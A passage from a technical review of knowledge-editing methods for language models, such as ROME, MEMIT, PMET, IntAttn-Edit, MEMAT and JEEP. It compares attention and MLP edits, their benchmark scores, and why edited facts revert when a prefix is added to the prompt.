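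MEGA also did better on two-step questions that don't name the edited subject. For example, after an edit to Prince's sibling, the model should give the new name when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. MEGA answered 45% of these questions correctly in GPT-2 XL and 25% in LLaMA2, compared with 0% and 4% for ROME. This fits the evidence that such questions depend on recall in higher layers. However, MEGA was trained on ten prompts per edit about logical consequences of the new fact, and ROME was not. On questions about the new answer, such as the new sibling's profession, MEGA scored only 7% in LLaMA2, while ROME scored 20%.

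### Why attention can carry either answer

The evidence that attention promotes the new answer is compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that late heads bring back the original one, because a head passes on information from whichever tokens it attends to.

Consider the new answer's lead over the original in the output of a single head. Let w be the head's attention to the subject and β the fraction of the edit's correction that survives in the current prompt. Ignoring the layers in between, the lead is roughly

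lead = w(βa − b) − (1 − w)c

- a is the support that the full correction gives the new answer.
- b is the support that the subject's remaining original information gives the original answer.
- c is the average support for the original answer from the other tokens.

As an invented example, let a be 10 and b be 2. On the edited prompt, β is 1, w is 0.6 and c is 1, so "krypton" leads by 4.4. A prefix that mentions radium might lower β and w to 0.3 each and raise c to 2. "Radium" then leads by 1.1, although the head's own weights are unchanged.

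Researchers have tested parts of this explanation separately. Long or unrelated text before a prompt can weaken the key match. A prefix trained by Baser and colleagues greatly reduced what the edited layers added. Ortu and colleagues found heads in an unedited model that promote an answer given earlier in the prompt. Direct measurements in edited models confirm that w can rise, but they were made on prompts where the new answer was wrong, not on prompts where the original answer returned.

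None of these studies measured whether w falls again when a prefix restores the original answer. It is also unknown whether the heads that deliver "krypton" on the plain prompt are the ones that deliver "radium" after a prefix. Holmov and colleagues and Cao and colleagues combined all the heads in a layer, and Xie and colleagues picked out individual heads by their support for the original answer. The failed edits that Cao and colleagues examined don't settle this, because they had never worked on their own prompts.

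Researchers could test the explanation by recording every attention head in one edited model, first on the plain prompt and then with a prefix that brings back "radium". They could then rerun the prefixed prompt with the attention weights from the plain prompt, matched token by token. If "krypton" returned, the loss of attention to the subject would be an important cause of the reversion. If "radium" remained, the more likely cause would be a weaker correction at the subject or support for "radium" from other components.

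## Editing experiments: whether including attention helps

If attention heads help bring back the original answer, changing them along with the MLP layers might make an edit hold better. SADR only limits how far attention shifts, and MEGA corrects attention outputs while the model runs. A more direct test is to edit the attention matrices themselves, which several teams have done since 2022. Most found small gains or a trade-off between scores, and almost none tried the kind of prompts that cause reversion.

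### What PMET changes

PMET optimises the outputs of both attention and MLP layers, but it then discards the attention part and changes only MLP matrices. Descriptions of PMET often say, incorrectly, that it edits both kinds of layer.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *PMET* that MEMIT's target for the MLP layers is not precise enough. MEMIT calculates a change for the whole residual stream, which also contains attention outputs, but makes the MLP layers supply it.

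Optimising the MLP output alone sometimes failed to reach the new answer. They therefore gave the search more freedom by adding an adjustable vector to each output, at the last subject token in the highest edited layer L:

a → a + δᵃ and m → m + δᵐ

Gradient descent chooses both vectors to minimise

loss = −φ · mean log P(new answer | prefix + prompt) + μ · KL(changed ‖ unchanged)

Both terms come from ROME's search for its new value. Here the KL term compares the model with and without the two vectors, and φ and μ set the balance between the two terms.

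PMET keeps m + δᵐ as the new value and drops δᵃ. It then updates the MLP output matrices with MEMIT's formula, except for how much of the remaining gap, V₁ − WK₁, each layer l has to supply. MEMIT divides the gap by L − l + 1, and PMET by the square root:

R(l) = (V₁ − WK₁) / √(L − l + 1)

With the six edited layers of GPT-J, the first layer's target is 41% of the gap instead of 17%.

Dropping δᵃ carries a risk, because the search reaches the new answer with help from attention that the edited model won't have.

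### Why PMET leaves the attention matrices alone

To decide whether attention also needed updating, Li and colleagues ran GPT-J on 1,209 factual prompts. At the final position, they compared the vector entering each attention or MLP layer with that layer's output, using cosine similarity and the overlap between the 50 highest-ranked words. After layer 15, the MLP outputs gradually settled in one direction, while the attention outputs kept changing. They concluded that attention mainly holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, so adding a new fact doesn't require changing the attention weights.

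The measurement only weakly supports that conclusion, because a head whose weights map Marie Curie to radium would also produce outputs that differ from its input. The comparison also covers only the final position, whereas PMET edits at the subject.

### Where PMET's gains come from

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, PMET scored 99.5% on efficacy, 92.8% on generalization and 71.4% on specificity. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7%. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, PMET's lead on generalization was larger (89.4% to 82.2%) and specificity was about equal. On zsRE, the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other on every measure.

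Li and colleagues also changed one part of PMET at a time in GPT-J:

| Version | Generalization, 1,000 edits | Specificity, 1,000 edits | Generalization, 10,000 edits | Specificity, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 96.1% | 80.1% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
| No δᵃ in the search | 96.6% | 79.1% | 89.0% | 71.6% |
| Attention matrices updated too | 96.8% | 78.9% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Even spread, as in MEMIT | 86.7% | 82.2% | 78.4% | 77.3% |

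The even spread makes by far the largest difference. With it, PMET's generalization after 10,000 edits is ten points below MEMIT's. PMET's advantage therefore seems to depend more on making larger changes to the MLP layers than on separating their outputs from those of attention. A fairer comparison would use MEMIT with the square-root rule. Including δᵃ in the search helped generalization only at 10,000 edits.

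Li and colleagues evaluated PMET using only standard scores. When Xie and colleagues later added prefixes, PMET edits in LLaMA3 reverted at least as often as those of other MLP methods.

### Updating attention and MLP matrices together

For the version in the third row of the table, Li and colleagues applied the same formula to the attention output matrices in the edited layers. In each layer, the key was the heads' combined result just before the matrix, and the value was the layer's attention output. After 10,000 edits, this raised generalization by 0.7 points and lowered specificity by 2.8. They suggest that attention matrices hold extraction patterns that many facts share, so a change that helps one fact can harm others. Yao and colleagues found circuits in which several types of fact share the same heads, which is consistent with this.

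Liu and colleagues, who traced Qwen2.5-7B, had more success with IntAttn-Edit. The method gives attention and MLP layers a share of the update that depends on their effects in causal tracing. For each layer l, let g be the correct answer's logit minus that of a frequent wrong answer. The traced effect is the part of the lost gap that restoring the layer brings back:

LD(l) = (g restored − g noisy) / (g normal − g noisy)

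Attention's share is

α = Σ_attention LD(l) / (Σ_MLP LD(l) + Σ_attention LD(l))

IntAttn-Edit calculates a MEMIT-style update Δ for each kind of matrix and scales the two:

Ŵ_MLP = W_MLP + (1 − α)Δ_MLP

Ŵ_attention = W_attention + αΔ_attention

In Qwen2.5-7B, α is 0.3, and the method edits attention in layers 2 to 4 and MLPs in layers 4 to 8. In Mistral-7B, α is 0.1, and the attention edits are in layers 3 to 6.

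The table gives results on zsRE after 500 edits. "Success" means the new answer is the model's top choice. Portability covers related questions whose answers should reflect the new fact, and locality is another name for specificity.

| Method | Mistral, success | Mistral, portability | Mistral, locality | Qwen, success | Qwen, portability | Qwen, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntAttn-Edit | 86.15% | 55.42% | 34.40% | 92.10% | 56.32% | 34.44% |
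| MEMIT | 83.58% | 54.22% | 32.76% | 91.06% | 54.74% | 32.53% |
| AlphaEdit | 57.49% | 37.83% | 21.06% | 86.89% | 52.17% | 29.74% |

IntAttn-Edit led MEMIT by one to three points. Its lead in edit success was larger on a second dataset, WikiData counterfact, where it scored 77.81% in Mistral and MEMIT scored 72.16%. In Qwen, however, AlphaEdit had a higher success rate than IntAttn-Edit after 300 zsRE edits, 94.98% to 93.96%.

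Edit success on zsRE improves more in Mistral, where attention receives only a tenth of the update, than in Qwen, where it receives nearly a third. Mistral also had more room for improvement, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from attention. But the MLP update is smaller than usual in both models, which can itself reduce the damage that hundreds of edits do to each other.

Liu and colleagues varied α and found that moderate values gave the best success and portability. Raising α strengthens the attention update and weakens the MLP update at the same time, so these results don't show which change is responsible. Testing the reduced MLP update without the attention update would separate the two effects.

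Li and colleagues updated attention and MLP matrices together in their 2023 ablation, using essentially the same formula as IntAttn-Edit, though the IntAttn-Edit paper describes its method as the first to do so. IntAttn-Edit adds a separate choice of layers for each kind of matrix and splits the update between them according to traced effect.

Liu and colleagues report standard scores, from prompts without prefixes that mention the original answer. Their attention edits are in roughly the first six layers, so they don't change the late heads that Xie and colleagues linked to reversion, such as those in layer 27 of LLaMA3. The attention and MLP updates both depend on keys from the last subject token, so a prefix that weakens the match for one might also weaken it for the other.

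### Corrections to sixteen heads

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, present a method that changes individual heads. MEMAT starts with an ordinary MEMIT edit. It then runs the model on statements that end in the original answer and on statements that end in the new one, and trains a small classifier on each head's output to tell them apart. The best heads allow about 80% accuracy. MEMAT picks the top 16 and adds a learned vector ω to the output o of each:

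o_h → o_h + ω_h

The training objective rewards a high probability for the new answers and penalises large corrections, using

penalty = (λ/16) Σ_h (‖ω_h‖ / ‖o_h‖)²

A further term is the KL penalty that ROME and PMET also use.

Tamayo and colleagues tested MEMAT on Åguila-7B, a model for English and Catalan. The table shows results for 1,000 edits made and tested in Catalan. For the last column, they trained the vectors on one set of facts and then used them with MEMIT edits to a different set.

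| Score | MEMIT | MEMAT | MEMAT, vectors from other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Generalization | 88.3% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Specificity | 70.5% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| New answer's average lead on paraphrases, in points | 40.4 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| True answer's average lead for other subjects, in points | 7.3 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

The first three rows barely change, and the differences are close to the margin of error. The new answer's lead grows more clearly. On English paraphrases, it rises from 22.2 to 27.8 points, even though all the training was in Catalan.

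The last column shows that the vectors do not store the edited facts. Each head receives the same ω for every prompt, so the correction cannot contain "krypton" for Marie Curie and a different answer for someone else. Tamayo and colleagues suggest that the corrections help the model use its existing knowledge better. The last row fits this explanation, because the model also became more confident about true facts that nobody had edited.

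A general boost to recall might not protect an edit. The prefixes that Baser and colleagues used to bring back original answers also improved recall in unedited models. If a prompt weakens the correction at the subject, MEMAT's vectors might strengthen either the original answer or the edited one. Tamayo and colleagues used the standard CounterFact prompts, so their results don't show which answer the vectors would strengthen.

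### Edits to the upper layers

In an appendix to the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues tried editing attention without changing the MLPs. Their method, AttnEdit, fine-tunes the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where causal tracing found attention's strongest effect. It limits the change in each weight to at most 0.001.

In one example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Models edited with AttnEdit and ROME both answered "Rome" on the prompt used for the edit. Asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the AttnEdit model described a symbol of France and then mentioned Paris, while the ROME model called it the symbol of Rome. Meng and colleagues conclude that late attention controls which words the model produces and that middle MLP layers recall the fact.

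The edits being compared differ in training method as well as in the component they change. On CounterFact, the same kind of constrained fine-tuning applied to an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL scored 99.1% on the edited prompts but only 48.7% on paraphrases. The fine-tuning may therefore explain much of AttnEdit's failure. In the Eiffel Tower example, the original answer does return after an attention edit, but in response to a reworded prompt rather than a prefix chosen to bring it back.

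Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, combined late edits with the usual early ones. They first used the logit lens on LLaMA 7B to follow the original and new answers through the unedited model, with 10,000 prompts:

- **Low layers:** At the last subject token, the original answer rose in rank, while the new one barely moved.
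- **Middle layers:** At the final position, both answers rose sharply.
- **High layers:** The original answer gained probability there, while the new answer fell in rank.

JEEP leaves attention unedited because its developers concluded that attention in the middle layers extracts every answer that suits the relation. It edits MLPs in the low layers at the subject and in the high layers at the final position. It searches for the two changes together, so that each is chosen in light of the other.

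The middle-layer result fits the relation heads in Pythia, which promote many typical answers. But two answers can both rise in rank even when attention promotes one much more strongly than the other. The result also comes from plain prompts in an unedited model, so it doesn't rule out that heads restore the original answer after a prefix.

JEEP's scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA 7B come with a useful set of variations:

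| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low MLP layers only | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| High MLP layers only | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| JEEP | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% |
| High-layer attention edited instead of high-layer MLPs | 99.0% | 86.6% | 73.8% |
| Both changes found, only the low one applied | 95.4% | 77.5% | 75.4% |

Adding an edit in the upper layers raised generalization by about five points, with little difference between editing MLPs and editing attention. Attention edits gave slightly better results on paraphrases and slightly worse ones on other subjects, as in PMET's ablation. On this evidence, editing the upper layers helps more than choosing attention over MLPs. CaKE's results on two-step questions are compatible with this, since CaKE trains MLPs in all layers and leaves attention matrices fixed.

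In the last row, JEEP searched for two changes together but applied only the lower one, and the edit worked less well than when it searched for that one alone. This is relevant to PMET's design because PMET also discards one of the two vectors it finds. However, PMET's two vectors are in the same layer, and its ablation does not show this loss.

The gains are modest across all methods. On GPT-J, JEEP scored 90.9% on paraphrases, between MEMIT and PMET. Shi and colleagues measured only efficacy, generalization and specificity. A late edit could in principle reduce U in the inequality fE > U, where U is the support for the original answer from sources other than the edited subject. A test with prefixes would show whether it does.

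### Whether tracing shows where to edit

IntAttn-Edit assumes that a component with a larger traced effect should receive more of the update. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested a similar assumption for MLP layers in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They separately traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, the effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

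They then edited each fact at several layers and scored the result as

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the new answer's probability. A score of 1 is the largest possible improvement.

Edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse on facts with stronger traced effects there (correlation −0.13), although they should work better if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the traced effect raised this to 94.8%. Results were much the same with paraphrases, with other subjects, on zsRE and in GPT-2 XL.

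Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that should depend more on where a fact is stored, including erasing the fact and making it more likely. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. It helped most in a task that closely resembled tracing, where the edit had to make the model answer correctly when the subject's tokens were noisy. Even in that task, editing an early or middle layer worked better regardless of the tracing results.

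An edit in one layer may be able to override information the model has gathered in others. ROME raised the new answer's probability almost as far as possible at every tested layer except the last, with average scores above 96%. An edit can therefore succeed without changing the place where the original fact is stored.

The result from Hase and colleagues removes much of the reason to expect that traced effects give the right share, but it does not directly refute IntAttn-Edit. They traced and edited only MLP layers, and they compared individual facts, whereas IntAttn-Edit uses one average share for the whole model.

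It also leaves open whether tracing can predict reversion. If an edit overrides a fact that other layers still hold, facts with strong traced effects outside the edited layers might return more often when a prefix is added to the prompt. Hase and colleagues did not test this, since they scored edits on the original prompt, paraphrases and other subjects.

### Changing fact lookup instead of extraction

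In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that tracing components by their effect on the output is a poor guide to where to edit, but argue that another kind of localization works. They distinguish the MLP layers that carry out subject enrichment, which they call fact lookup, from the components that extract the answer. If an edit changes only extraction, "radium" remains in the subject's vector, and a different prompt can still retrieve it.

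They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset contained 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, they first found the components that affect the output directly, then the MLPs that contribute most to the output through those components.

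They fine-tuned the selected components on 16 or 64 changed facts. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing, random components, all MLPs or the whole model. Most of the selections had the same number of trainable weights.

Three tests went beyond the usual scores:

- **Multiple choice:** The question listed the original answer, the new answer and two others. When the edits changed individual athletes' sports, the lookup edits led to the new answer more often than the other selections by over 40%. They also did best on CounterFact.
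- **Relearning:** The researchers retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, up to 63% of the lost accuracy returned. After lookup edits, about 20% did.
- **Internal vectors:** They trained classifiers on unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. In the early layers, models edited with the help of causal tracing still showed the original sport almost every time. Lookup edits left much less of it.

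The multiple-choice test is the closest any of these methods comes to a prompt that causes reversion, because the question includes the original answer. Unlike the prefixes of Xie and colleagues, the question also includes the new answer. The test also provides worked examples of other multiple-choice questions.

The results are evidence against editing attention instead of MLPs. Guo and colleagues found that unrestricted training, or training limited to components chosen by causal tracing, changed a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup layers, and those edits were easier to undo. AttnEdit also failed on reworded prompts, which fits this pattern. But the extraction components include late MLP layers as well as attention heads, and none of the comparisons added attention changes to a good edit of the lookup layers.

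The lookup layers for the sports facts are the ones where a classifier's accuracy rises, so it is less surprising that a classifier makes errors after those layers are trained. The relearning result covers only individual athletes, because on CounterFact the original answers barely returned, whichever components were selected. Guo and colleagues compared different targets for fine-tuning, so their results don't show how lookup edits would compare with MEMIT. They do suggest that an MLP edit can hold better if it changes more of the layers that build up the subject's vector.

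### Edits through dormant pathways

A successful edit to attention would not show that attention had stored the original fact, because an intervention can control a model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

A very small network is enough to show how. Its input x is either 1 or −1, its three hidden units take the values (x, x, 0), and its output is

y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂ + 2·h₃

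The output equals x, and only h₁ contributes to it. The second unit contains x but has no effect on the output, and the third could affect it but is always zero.

If we take the network's run on x = 1 and replace its component along the direction (0, 1, 1) with the one from x = −1, the hidden units change from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1) and the output becomes −1. This is exactly the effect we would expect from changing the stored value of x. But h₁ is still 1, and the change works entirely through h₃, which is inactive in normal runs.

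Researchers found a similar case in a language model that completes sentences such as "Lisa and Max went to the park and Max gave a flower to". They used gradient descent to search an MLP layer for a single direction that encodes which name comes first. Changing that direction lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.3 logits. Replacing the layer's whole output raised the lead by about 0.4, so the layer was not supplying information about name order in normal runs. They also found a direction with a strong effect when the MLP had random weights.

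Editing methods such as ROME, PMET, RETS and MEMAT are open to the same problem because they accept any vector that produces the new answer. ROME works at almost every layer of GPT-J, regardless of where tracing locates the fact, as we would expect if many edits work through a different route from the one the model normally uses to recall facts.
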